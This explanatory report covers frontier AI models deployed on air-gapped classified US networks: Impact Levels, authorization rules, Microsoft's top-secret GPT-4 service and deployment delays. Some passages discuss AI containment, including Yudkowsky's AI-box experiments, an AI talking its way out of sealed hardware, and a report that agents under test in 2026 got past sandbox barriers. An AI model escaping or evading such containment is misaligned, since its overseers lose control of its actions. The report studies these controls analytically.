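# Frontier AI models on air-gapped and classified government networks

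## What a classified network is, and why AI models on one are an exception

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sell access to their models over the internet, and most customers use them that way. Since 2024, governments have also installed frontier models on networks that carry secret or top secret information and have no connection to the internet. In May 2024, Microsoft installed a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on such a network for US intelligence agencies. No major language model had run fully apart from the internet before, according to a Microsoft executive quoted in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). In 2026, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified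 networks, according to *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Developers gave the public versions of these models web browsers and the ability to run code in 2023, and control of whole computers from late 2024. By comparison, running a model on a sealed network looks like a precaution against AI. Whether it was intended as one depends on who asked for the network to be sealed and why.

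### How a commercial model normally runs

A trained model is a file of weights, many billions of numbers that training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. Anyone with the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model, so most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers, or on those of a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. Customers send questions to a data centre and receive the answers its servers compute, but they never hold the file. Open-weight models are the exception, since their developers publish the weights for anyone to run.

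A developer that hosts its own model can replace it overnight, screen requests and answers with classifiers (smaller programs that flag, say, a request for help with a weapon), keep logs, and close the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy (the written rules on what customers may do). These measures, together with the training that makes a model refuse some requests, form the safety stack. Only the trained refusals are part of the model's weights. If the model moves to a network that the developer cannot reach, somebody has to rebuild the other measures there or do without them.

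The same arrangement worries intelligence agencies because analysts' questions leave the agency's network. A question can itself be secret, since it shows what the agency knows or wants to know. A hosted model's weights do not change while it answers, but the developer may store the conversation and train a later model on it, and that model might repeat the content to users outside the agency. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge of the 2024 system, gave Manson roughly this reason for wanting a model that could read files without learning from them.

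### Classified networks and the air gap

A classified network is one that a government has approved for secret or top secret information. The main American network for secret information is SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network), and its top secret counterpart is JWICS (the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System). For its users, SIPRNet is something like a second, smaller internet. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Department of Defense's networks, offers e-mail, web services and file transfer on it, along with gateways to secret information held by other federal agencies, the intelligence services and allies, according to DISA's short service description, *Secret IP*.

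SIPRNet carries the Global Command and Control System, which commanders use to direct forces. Software on SIPRNet may have no route to the public internet and still share a network with systems far more consequential than most websites. A model's access to systems inside such a network is therefore a separate matter from its access to the internet.

"Air gap" ordinarily means that a system has no network connection to the outside. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security standards for the US government's most sensitive systems, defines it more precisely as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection and between which data moves "only manually, under human control" (CNSS, 2015). Officials call moving files between networks of different classification "cross-domain transfer". Some transfer systems inspect and pass files automatically, so the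 links they create are not air gaps under the CNSS definition.

A model and each later version of it enter an air-gapped network by the same route as any other file. TechTarget's *Air gapping* lists manual updating among the main drawbacks of the method, because administrators must fetch and install every patch themselves. A developer may replace a frontier model several times a year, so the copy inside the network can fall behind the one outside.

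Vendors and officials also use "air-gapped" for two different arrangements. A physically separate network has its own servers and cables, usually in its own guarded rooms. With logical separation, two sets of users share hardware or lines, and software keeps them apart. TechTarget's examples are encryption and access rights based on a user's role. Physical separation fails when somebody carries the wrong thing across the gap. Logical separation can also fail through a programming flaw or a careless setting, which a distant attacker or a capable program inside the network might find.

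In practice, classified networks combine physical separation with encryption. The computers at a base may be physically separate from all unclassified systems, while traffic between bases travels over long-distance lines and satellite links that others could intercept. Encryption protects that traffic, and DISA requires SIPRNet customers to supply the encryption devices.

### Impact Levels

The Department of Defense uses a scale of Impact Levels for cloud services, meaning computing that a provider rents out from its own data centres. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) defines each level by how sensitive the information is and how much harm would follow from a loss of its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

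| Level | Information | How the Department's users connect |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information, and unclassified information of low sensitivity | Over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires or allows agencies to protect | Mostly through the Department's own unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information in need of more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mostly through the Department's own unclassified network |
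| IL6 | Information up to secret | Through private SIPRNet connections or other approved circuits |
| IL7 | Information above secret | Outside DISA's guide |

The last row, IL7, is included for convenience. DISA's guide stops at secret, and Breaking Defense calls IL7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

One provider can sell at several levels. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has approval for its ordinary eastern and western US data centres at IL2, for a separate government cloud at IL4 and IL5, and for a Secret Region at IL6. The software can be much the same at each level, and DISA expects the infrastructure at IL6 to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially. The levels differ in how systems are separated. The lower levels rely largely on software barriers, although IL5 also requires physical separation from customers outside the federal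 government. At IL6 the provider must dedicate the whole infrastructure to government use, as a closed environment in a facility approved for secret information, but software is still enough to separate one federal customer's systems from another's.

Neither of DISA's two criteria concerns what a program can do, so a spreadsheet and a frontier model that process the same secret file need the same level. Either one could cause a loss of integrity by corrupting the file. The classification of the data is enough to explain why a model is behind the IL6 barrier.

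### Three purposes of a barrier

The barrier around a classified network blocks traffic in both directions. It can keep secrets in, keep attackers out, and keep a model from acting on the outside world. Because the same barrier does all three, its existence is poor evidence of why it was built. To help separate the motives, one can ask whether the barrier would stay if the data were public, and whether it would stay if the data were secret but an ordinary program replaced the model.

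If the purpose of isolating a model is to keep secrets in, the need for isolation should depend on the data the model handles. Officials would require isolation for every program that handles material of a given classification, under rules older than the model, and would let the same model run on the open internet for unclassified work. The concerns they cite would be about leaks, such as questions ending up in a developer's logs or documents getting into training data. The owners of the information and the security officers responsible for it would be the ones insisting on isolation.

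Keeping attackers out overlaps with protecting secrets, since most attackers come for secrets, and DISA treats the two dangers together. Its list of risks in shared clouds includes flaws in the software that divides one machine among many customers, and the access that a provider's privileged staff have to customers' systems. The motive of keeping attackers out is clearest where there is nothing secret to steal, as when a power company cuts its control system off from the internet to guard against sabotage. For an AI model, the evidence of this motive would be requirements meant to prevent intrusion, tampering with the model, or theft of the weights. Weight theft is harder to classify because the thief is an ordinary attacker but the target is the model. A barrier against it exists because of the model, even though nobody expects the model to misbehave.

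If a barrier were meant to keep the model from acting outside the network, the decision to isolate it would follow from tests of what the model can do, and a weaker model working with the same data would not need isolation. The restriction would still apply if the model moved to unclassified work. Whoever imposed it would also care about the model's reach within the network (which files it can open, which programs it can start, whose credentials it uses), because a model on SIPRNet could do some of the worst things without leaving the network. Someone would also have tested the barrier by having the model itself try to get past it. An operator who seals a model off from the internet but gives it broad permissions on internal databases shows little sign of this concern.

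None of these signs is conclusive alone. People give reasons that suit them in press statements, so a contract clause or a standing rule deserves more weight. Several motives can also coexist, since a developer may welcome a barrier for different reasons than the customer who demanded it. Officials may also have recorded worries about a model in classified documents, so the absence of such worries from public documents is only moderate evidence against containment as a motive.

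### The older expectation of a box

Long before these products existed, people who worried about advanced AI discussed isolation almost entirely as containment. In 2002 Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of machine intelligence, described the idea in order to attack it. An imagined speaker proposes keeping an AI in "sealed hardware", with one communications channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. Yudkowsky replies that an AI more intelligent than people would talk its way out, because the humans at the other end are not secure. He tested the claim twice that year in private text chats of at least two hours, playing the AI against a volunteer who would receive $10 in the first test and $20 in the second for refusing to release him. Both volunteers let him out. He kept the conversations secret and called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". In a later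 post, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he quoted some readers who suspected a fake. Two unpublished conversations in which a human played the AI establish very little about real systems, but the proposal and Yudkowsky's reply set the terms of the debate about "boxing".

A decade later, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea an academic treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They examined ways to control what they called an Oracle AI, a system that does nothing in the world except answer questions, and judged that even this narrow design presented considerable difficulties. Both texts concern machines well beyond human ability and express doubt that a box would hold, but they take for granted that builders of a powerful AI might want one. A question-answering model on a sealed government network resembles the Oracle fairly closely from the outside, but that doesn't show that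 it was sealed off for the same reasons.

### How public models gained their tools

In the rules for his test, Yudkowsky mentioned a gatekeeper who allows the AI "input-only access" to the internet through a connection that can send arbitrary GET requests, the kind that fetch web pages. He listed this among the things a real AI could obviously use to escape. On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced a browser for ChatGPT that made only GET requests, and presented that limit as a safety measure. OpenAI's decision does not refute Yudkowsky, because he had a superhuman machine in mind and GPT-4 was not one. But it shows how soon a commercial developer opened a channel that people in the older discussion had regarded as an escape route.

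The same announcement included a code interpreter, which let the model write and run programs in a sandbox, a walled-off environment without internet access. OpenAI extended it to all paying subscribers in July 2023. That month the company also withdrew the browser because it could show users the full text of pages against the publishers' wishes. The withdrawal was unrelated to containment, and OpenAI restored the browser in September.

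AI models then gained the ability to control computers. In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which Claude receives pictures of a screen and replies with mouse movements and keystrokes. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser. An agent here is a model that works through a task in many steps, choosing each action based on the result of the last one. Anthropic's Claude Code, released in February 2025, reads and edits files and runs commands on a programmer's own machine. In July 2025 OpenAI combined browsing, code and a virtual computer in ChatGPT agent.

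Developers kept some barriers during these years but made them smaller. Anthropic advised customers to run computer use inside a virtual machine with few privileges and a short list of permitted websites, and OpenAI had Operator ask the user before a purchase. These are software barriers around a single task, and the customer can adjust them. In 2026, some agents under test got past barriers like these and acted on outside systems.

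By then, the ordinary commercial model came with a browser, a code interpreter and tools for operating other software. A copy on a classified network can also have the last two, because they need only files and programs it can access on that network. The air gap cuts off the open web and the developer's live connection to the model. Who requires this separation in each government deployment where it has lasted, and is it meant to keep secrets in, keep attackers out, or keep the model from acting outside the network?

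## The security and procurement rules that apply

In the United States, when an official classifies the information that a user wants a model to read, that decision limits who may see the information and which systems may carry it. More technical rules then enforce those limits by requiring separate servers and closed connections.

### From a secret document to a separate network

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the basic rules for classifying information. Officials may classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if it falls into one of eight categories, such as military plans or intelligence sources, and if they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. They classify it as secret if they expect "serious" damage and as top secret if they expect "exceptionally grave" damage.

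A person may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and their work requires it. These conditions apply to people and do not fit a program that reads documents. They still rule out an ordinary hosted chatbot, because the developer's employees who can open its logs would gain access to whatever an analyst had typed. The order also makes agency heads responsible for procedures that keep unauthorized persons out of networks with classified information and preserve the information's integrity, but these provisions do not require a separate network.

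The regulation that implements the order comes closer to requiring an air gap, but the regulation itself requires only secured and approved systems. Under eCFR's *Safeguarding*, the government's online text of the relevant chapter, holders of classified information must not communicate it over unsecured data circuits. They may send top secret and secret information electronically only over approved communications systems, though secret information may also go by registered mail. For computer networks, the regulation refers agencies to the standards of the Committee on National Security Systems and to an intelligence directive, ICD 503. It also lets agency heads adopt alternative measures if these still deter and detect unauthorized disclosure.

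The Department of Defense's explicit requirement is in the cloud guide. At IL6, DISA requires a closed environment that includes the management plane, the connections through which administrators run and repair the service. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* quotes an apparently older edition of the guide, which described the environment as "connected only to SIPRNet". A company can run the environment in its own building instead of on a military base if the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) clears the site.

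The rule about management affects how a developer updates and monitors an AI model. Both normally run through connections of this kind, but at IL6 they have to happen inside the closed environment, and the people who do the work must qualify too. DISA allows only US citizens to access systems with classified information, though it sets no nationality restriction at IL2. A developer that wants its staff to review flagged conversations would need US citizens with clearances working on the secret network. DISA imposed these limits to protect the data, but they also remove the people and connections that a developer's safeguards usually depend on.

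Intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, the current version of ICD 503, which the Director of National Intelligence signed on 25 October 2024. It applies to systems that handle Sensitive Compartmented Information, a category of intelligence with extra limits on access, and to other systems that the agencies operate mainly with intelligence funds. The directive does not define an air gap, but it requires officials to approve each system separately on each "security fabric", such as top secret, secret or unclassified, which implies separate networks. Agencies must also permit connections between approved systems, including those of foreign partners, if the connections meet common standards, so a top secret network can be connected to many other approved systems.

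### How a service gets its authorization

An authorization to operate is an official's written acceptance of a defined level of risk from running a system in a particular place. For commercial cloud services, the Department of Defense makes this decision in two steps. DISA first judges whether a service is secure enough to hold the Department's information, and the customer's official then judges whether to put a particular mission's information there.

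At IL4 and above, some part of the Department has to sponsor the provider's application. To offer a service at IL6, the provider must also be under contract to the Department or another federal agency, so an AI developer can't build a secret cloud first and look for government customers afterwards.

An accredited outside assessor then tests the service. The required controls start with the high baseline of FedRAMP, the government-wide programme for approving cloud services, and DISA adds others for national security systems and for classified information. Much of the guide's own detail concerns how the provider separates customers, encrypts stored data, screens staff, secures buildings and controls logins. For a service in a company's own facility, DISA and DCSA jointly check the assessor's report. DISA's authorizing official signs the provisional authorization, which covers only one named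 service.

In the second step, the customer, which the Department calls the mission owner, selects a service approved for the kind of information the customer holds, configures it and documents the result. The customer's authorizing official considers DISA's findings, accepts the remaining risk and signs the authorization to operate. If DISA has not approved the service for wider use, that authorization covers only the official's own component.

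ODNI prescribes a similar sequence for the intelligence agencies. The authorizing official is normally the agency's chief information officer and must be a government employee, not a contractor. That official appoints a security assessor, who tests the system but may not approve it. The official may authorize the system, authorize it with conditions, or refuse, and must give reasons. More junior officials can authorize a system only if a breach would cause moderate harm at most. Agencies should accept each other's assessments wherever possible and test the differences in configuration when a system moves to a new environment. An agency can therefore adopt a model service without repeating every test that another agency has already run.

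After a system is authorized, its provider must give the Department 30 days' notice of a significant change, which DISA describes as one likely to affect the system's security state. DISA informs the customers, who review the effect on their own missions. For services in the FedRAMP catalogue, the outside assessor tests again once the provider has made the change. A provider that makes a risky change without approval can lose its authorization.

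Under DISA's definition, whether a new version of a model is a significant change depends on what else changes. If the new model uses the same servers, accounts and connections, a provider could argue that the security state is the same, even if the model answers very differently. Adding a tool that lets the old model write to a database would be much harder to describe as routine, because the tool needs new permissions. The test concerns the system around the model, so a small change in access could matter more than a large gain in the model's ability.

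### Models as software components

Government customers ask Anthropic whether its models themselves have FedRAMP authorization. Anthropic's *Public Sector FAQs* (2026) says that FedRAMP and the Impact Levels certify cloud services, while AI models are "software components" that run inside authorized environments. It says customers stay in compliance through the platform that hosts the models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this reading, since it means new models don't need separate applications, but it fits DISA's practice of authorizing specific services.

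When a company sells a finished application over the cloud, DISA draws the authorization boundary around the application and everything that supports it. The application needs its own authorization even if it runs on an approved cloud. A model inside the application falls within that boundary, and the general controls cover it along with the rest of the software. However, none of the steps above requires a separate assessment of the model, for example of how often it refuses requests, whether it follows instructions hidden in a document, or what it could do with a compiler.

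The approval covers the environment rather than the model, so one model can be available at several levels at once. In March 2026 Anthropic offered Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service, at IL5 in the government cloud and at IL6 in the AWS Secret Region. Offering it at IL6 did not require evidence that Claude was safer or more dangerous there than at IL5.

The same rule gives AI developers a reason to enter the market through a cloud company. An application on an authorized cloud inherits that cloud's security controls, so its developer has less to prove than one that builds its own cloud. DISA strongly recommends that providers rely only on other services the Department has already authorized. The few companies that run secret and top secret clouds therefore control an easier route into the market.

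The tools available to customers also depend on the product and the data. In March 2026, Anthropic's stand-alone government application did not yet include Claude Code. Anthropic planned to add it that year and meanwhile directed customers to Amazon's and Google's authorized clouds. Customers who sign Anthropic's agreement for health data lose web search, even though they are not on a classified network and use the same model as customers who have search.

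One objection is that the general rules already restrain a dangerous model, since the Impact Levels account for harm such as corrupted files. ODNI requires agencies to follow "zero trust" principles, under which nobody gains access merely by being inside the network and systems must keep verifying each user. The directive also allows for a "non-person entity" that uses a shared resource, and an AI agent would fit that description. An official who distrusted a model could authorize it on the condition that it never start another program.

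These are good ways to limit a model inside a network. But the rules apply them to every program, and one official would decide whether to impose the condition about starting programs. Some officials may have imposed such conditions, but this is hard to confirm because agencies rarely publish authorization decisions for classified systems. The written rules don't require such conditions or make the separate network depend on them.

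The order dates from 2009, so the fact that it doesn't mention language models proves nothing, but the other rules are much newer. The Director of National Intelligence signed the current version of ICD 503 five months after Microsoft had installed a GPT-4 model for intelligence agencies, and it doesn't mention AI. Neither do the provisions on Impact Levels, separation and changes to software in DISA's guide, whose edition described here followed in January 2025. The officials who revised these rules had every opportunity to learn that such models were arriving on classified networks, and they left the grounds for isolation unchanged.

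### Rules written for AI

The US government set rules for AI in separate documents. On 24 October 2024, one day before the new ICD 503, President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. It called for government tests of frontier models, including classified tests of their ability to assist cyberattacks. A framework issued with it prohibited some uses, including removing humans from decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. For other "high-impact" uses, agencies had to assess risks, test the system and maintain human oversight. These rules covered what a model can do and how people use it, while the choice of network remained a matter for the security rules.

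In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which Biden had commissioned the memorandum. The revocation did not itself cancel the memorandum, but Trump also directed officials to review the actions taken under the revoked order. The replacement order, Executive Order 14179, made American dominance in AI the goal.

A year later the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, quoted that goal in the opening of its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, one of three coordinated memoranda dated 9 January. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes the three as an agenda for AI, data and innovation at "wartime speed". Under the strategy, according to accounts published at the time, the Department was to field the newest models within 30 days of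 their public release, and procurement officials were to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services.

The 30-day target is hard to meet under DISA's change control. If a new model counts as a significant change, the notice period alone would use up the 30 days, and the assessor would still have to run tests. The Department could meet the target by treating new models as routine updates, having providers give notice before release, or shortening the process. Treating new models as routine updates would make the software-component reading very important in practice, because it would allow a much more capable model onto a secret network with less scrutiny than a new database connection.

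Lawful-use terms remove restrictions that the developer would otherwise impose through its usage policy, but they do not move a model from one network to another. The Department and Anthropic later disputed these terms. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* relayed a Reuters report that the Department's technology chief, Emil Michael, wanted models available at every classification level, and that officials thought the military should be free to use them in any way that US law allows. OpenAI had just agreed to provide its models on an unclassified network with more than three million users, with many of its usual restrictions removed. The officials' demand for models with fewer restrictions on classified networks suggests that they regard those networks as a place to do secret work rather than a way to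 contain the models.

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, commits the government to hardening its systems against external threats. Its third section instructs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, adds that developers are to share certain new models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before other partners receive them.

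A policy of containment would need a classified benchmark of this kind, since somebody has to measure a model before deciding that it is too dangerous to connect. So far the benchmark is separate from the Impact Levels, whose criteria do not include a model's score. A future standard could change that by tying a model's permissions to its measured abilities. Lawfare notes that the order's second section directs the Committee on National Security Systems to act on upgrading American systems for advanced AI, and federal regulation already requires agencies to follow the committee's standards on classified networks. The administration's stated reasons still concern attackers, however. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026), from the same month, presents the updating of national security systems as a response to cybersecurity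 challenges.

### The same question on two networks

Suppose an analyst at a US military command wants to know how many cargo ships a foreign port can unload in a day. The command can use a model that a cloud company hosts both in its commercial data centres and in its secret region.

On Monday the analyst gives the model a report published by the port authority. The information is public, which makes it IL2. For such data, DISA accepts FedRAMP approval at the moderate level or above without issuing its own written authorization, but the command's official still has to accept the risk. AWS's ordinary US data centres qualify. The analyst connects over the internet, and the definition of IL2 would not prevent the model from using a web browser to look for newer figures.

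On Tuesday the analyst has a secret assessment of the same port, based on a human source's reports. The model and the question are the same. Because the assessment is classified under the 2009 White House order, the analyst may no longer send the text over an unsecured circuit. The command must also choose a cloud service that matches its data. STIG Viewer (2024), a website that reproduces the Department's security checklists, lists the equivalent duty for unclassified national security information, which belongs at IL5, as a high-severity requirement. A secret document belongs at IL6, so the analyst has to use the secret region, over SIPRNet or another approved circuit. That environment is closed, so the browser can no longer reach the public web.

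The model's answer is now secret too, even if it is a single number. The White House order requires anyone who extracts or summarizes classified information to carry its markings over to the new document, so the analyst can't paste the number into an ordinary email. The analyst could, however, ask Monday's less sensitive question on Tuesday's network, because an Impact Level sets a maximum for the sensitivity of the data but no minimum.

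Work with public documents can also end up on the secret network. The White House order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not and its disclosure would damage national security. Language models are well suited to combining facts this way. If an analyst asked one to merge port records, satellite photographs and shipping schedules into an assessment of where their command might land troops, officials could classify the result even though every source was public.

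The command can also move the work from the secret network back to the open internet if officials declassify the port assessment and clear it for release. This holds even if the cloud company has since replaced the model with a far more capable one.

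## GPT-4 in Microsoft's top secret cloud

Microsoft opened its Azure Government Top Secret cloud to American agencies in August 2021, as Waters reported in *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021). OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until 14 March 2023, so the cloud can't have been cut off from the internet because of the model. The open question is why agencies wanted GPT-4 inside it.

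US agencies already had other ways to use such models. In 2023 Microsoft gave government customers access to OpenAI's models through an encrypted link from its government cloud to its commercial one, and said that queries never stayed on the commercial side, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Brings OpenAI Tech to US Agencies*. The CIA launched its own ChatGPT-like service that year to sift public information. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Has a New Offline AI Service Designed for U.S. Spies* (2024) noted that the agency did not use the service on classified documents. An air gap rules out even an encrypted link, so Microsoft had to run the model inside the top secret cloud for use on top secret documents.

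### Installed in May 2024, approved in January 2025

William Chappell told Manson that his team at Microsoft began the project in 2022, unsure how to do it. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model went live on Thursday, 2 May 2024, and Microsoft announced it the following Tuesday. It could answer questions and write code, and about 10,000 people could in theory access it.

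The intelligence agencies had not yet tested or accredited the model, however. Chappell described the installation at the time as one for the Department of Defense to test, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI’s GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. Several intelligence agencies belong to the Department, so Manson and DefenseScoop may have been describing the same users. "Deployed" meant that the model was running, not that an official had accepted the risk of using it for regular top secret work.

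That acceptance took another eight and a half months. In Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), dated 16 January, the executive Douglas Phillips announced that 26 more products in the top secret cloud had authorization to operate under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' security directive. These included Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. Phillips gave GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Microsoft had installed the previous May, as an example of what agencies could now use.

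The terms Phillips listed are about data. Prompts, answers and training data stay inside the top secret cloud, and Microsoft does not pass them to OpenAI or other customers or use them to improve any product. Customers may fine-tune a model (train it further on their own material) and may run open-weight models through another of the 26 products. Phillips mentioned no limit on what the model may do and no test of its abilities. This is weak evidence about what the officials examined, because a company blog post would be unlikely to include either and the authorization documents are not public.

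Secret-level approval came slightly later because a different authority grants it. DISA authorized Azure OpenAI for IL6 in early February 2025, according to Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025). Microsoft did not announce this until 16 April, so its announcements can trail events by two months.

Both approvals cover Microsoft's service, not all OpenAI products. In February 2026, more than a year after agencies gained approved access to GPT-4o, ChatGPT itself still lacked clearance for top secret work, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

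Microsoft also took over much of the control that a developer normally has. OpenAI's usage policy may have had little force even before the air gap. Gizmodo's *Pentagon reportedly used Microsoft workaround to test OpenAI models despite ban* relayed a Wired report that the Pentagon experimented with Azure OpenAI in 2023, when OpenAI still prohibited military use. A Microsoft spokesperson told Wired that Microsoft's terms of service applied. If the report is right, OpenAI lost control over such uses when it let Microsoft resell its models. The air gap also prevents OpenAI from monitoring them, because it never receives the prompts.

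### How a model crosses an air gap

Manson reported that Microsoft placed the model and "key elements that support it" in the isolated cloud. Microsoft has not published its transfer procedure, but the software and the rules for such networks determine most of the steps.

Engineers first assemble a complete package containing the weights, the program that runs them, the program that turns text into the numerical units the model processes, and the services for logins, logging and screening. Commercial software often downloads missing parts from the internet when it starts. This fails inside an air gap, so engineers must find every such dependency beforehand and either include it or remove the need for it.

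Staff then carry the package across on approved storage media or send it through a controlled cross-domain transfer. Before and after the move, they can compute a checksum, a short value that changes if the file changes. They can also scan the software for malicious code, but this reveals almost nothing about how the weights will behave when run.

The copying itself is quick. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. It would fit on one portable drive, and copying it at 200 megabytes a second would take less than three hours.

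Running the model is harder, because the weights have to fit in the memory of specialized chips inside the network. Microsoft's *Unlocking New Possibilities* (2025), a December post with almost the same title as the one from January, gives the specifications of chips the company had added to its secret and top secret clouds. Each machine has eight Nvidia H200 chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total. One copy of the hypothetical model would need two machines, plus memory for the text it is processing, and thousands of users need many copies. A commercial service can send a surge of requests to another data centre, but an isolated service has only the chips physically installed on its network.

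The weights stay fixed while the model answers questions, as they do in an ordinary hosted model. The chips combine the weights with the numbers that represent the text and keep the intermediate results in temporary memory. They write nothing back to the weights, so the next user gets the same model.

Fixed weights also protect secrets from other users on the same network, which the air gap does not. The 10,000 potential users would not all have had permission to see the same secrets. If Microsoft had trained the model on one analyst's questions, the model might have revealed them to another analyst. An agency that fine-tunes its own copy takes on that risk and has to restrict who can use the copy.

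Because the model does not learn from use and can't browse, other software must supply new information with each question. Microsoft sells Azure AI Search for this purpose, and *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) describes it as available in the classified clouds. A typical system splits an agency's documents into passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for passages with similar meanings. When an analyst asks how quickly a port can unload ships, the system finds passages whose wording or embeddings are similar to the question's. It adds those passages to the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Staff can add new reports to the search index without changing the model.

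The search also determines much of what the model can reach. If the search runs with the analyst's permissions, the model receives only documents the analyst could have opened anyway. If it runs with broad permissions of its own, the model may summarize a file the analyst has no right to see. Microsoft has not said how intelligence agencies configured these permissions.

### The reasons given, and the doubts at GCHQ

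Chappell's main reason for the design was to prevent leaks. He wanted the government to keep its model "clean" of secret information, and he stressed that only the US government could access the network. Consistent with this, government users could ask OpenAI's models unclassified questions through Microsoft's commercial service, while top secret documents required complete separation.

Manson also wrote that spy agencies feared hackers might steal the data, though she named no official who had raised this concern. The purpose here is to keep attackers out, and the feared loss was again a loss of secrets. The agencies had a recent reason to worry about Microsoft. Shortly before the announcement, Gizmodo noted, a Department of Homeland Security review had blamed the company for the exposure of senior officials' emails and said its security culture needed an overhaul.

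Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the CIA, told a conference in April 2024 that the first country to use generative AI on its intelligence would win the race, and that she wanted it to be the United States. Her remarks explain why the agencies wanted a model, but not why they isolated it. An official trying to be first would gladly do without the air gap if the secrecy of the data allowed it.

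Chappell gave DefenseScoop a more ordinary motive, saying the Department was "swimming in data" from its sensors and also had proposals and personnel paperwork to sort through.

The chief data scientist of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, doubted that language models were good enough for intelligence work. The agency identifies him only as Adam C. The Stack reported that in a 2023 article he co-wrote, he saw promise in language models as basic assistants for repetitive tasks but thought intelligence work needed systems that could reason about situations that had not occurred. He preferred research on hybrids that combine statistical learning with explicit logic. In April 2024, according to a journalist's posts on X that The Stack quoted, he called language models "a really sketchy technology" for analysts, who have a duty to be right. He said that whenever people had claimed a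 model was reasoning, it had turned out to be repeating something it had memorized. OpenAI released its first dedicated reasoning model that September, so his remarks are evidence of professional opinion at the time but little evidence about the models Microsoft installed later.

These doubts relate to none of the three purposes of a barrier. A wrong answer about a port misleads a commander on a sealed network as easily as on an open one, and the remedy is for an analyst to check the sources. However, Adam C and Carter (2024) noted in *Large language models and intelligence analysis* that a chatbot might refuse a question on moral grounds and later answer it anyway, which does bear on safeguards. A model keeps its trained refusals when its weights are moved to an air-gapped network, but an agency that relied on them would have been relying on a safeguard its British colleagues had seen fail.

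In these accounts, nobody cited the danger of GPT-4 acting on its own as a reason for the air gap. The agencies may have considered that danger during the months of testing, but Microsoft's later plans for the classified clouds do not suggest that it sees the gap as a way to restrict what models do. In January 2026, Microsoft said it was improving support for agentic work in those clouds, along with monitoring and safety guardrails. By October 2026, it was advertising OpenAI's models for building agents at every level up to top secret.

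### Where the delay comes from

GPT-4 reached the top secret cloud 415 days after its public release. For later models the wait was shorter:

| Model and destination | Public release | Arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, top secret, for testing | 14 March 2023 | 2 May 2024 | 415 days |
| GPT-4o, top secret, in the approved service | 13 May 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 248 days |
| GPT-5.2, secret and top secret | 11 December 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 35 days |
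| GPT-5.6, unclassified government cloud | 9 July 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 62 days |

The arrival dates are mostly those of Microsoft's announcements, so the true delays may be somewhat shorter.

Construction took up all of the 415 days between GPT-4's public release and its arrival in the top secret cloud. The project took 18 months and ended in May 2024, so it began around November 2022, four months before the public release. Copying the model file across could have taken an afternoon. The agencies then needed another 259 days to test and accredit the service, about 38 percent of the 674 days from GPT-4's release to its approval.

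Microsoft did not have to repeat most of this work for GPT-5.2. It already had an approved service in both clouds, and it had announced the new H200 chips there one week before OpenAI released the model. In Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026), Phillips wrote that government customers' requests for faster access had sped up the release, but he mentioned no new authorization. Microsoft may have added the model as an update to the approved service, which would fit the view that a model is a software component, or it may have given officials notice before the public release.

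The air gap seems to add little delay. In April 2026, three months after GPT-5.2 reached the secret and top secret clouds, Microsoft still listed GPT-5.1 as the new model in Azure Government, its cloud for unclassified work. GPT-5.6 then took 62 days to reach Azure Government, almost twice as long as GPT-5.2 took to reach the classified clouds. If isolation were the main obstacle, new models would reach the unclassified cloud sooner. Customers' priorities and the supply of chips are more likely explanations, although Microsoft has confirmed only the first.

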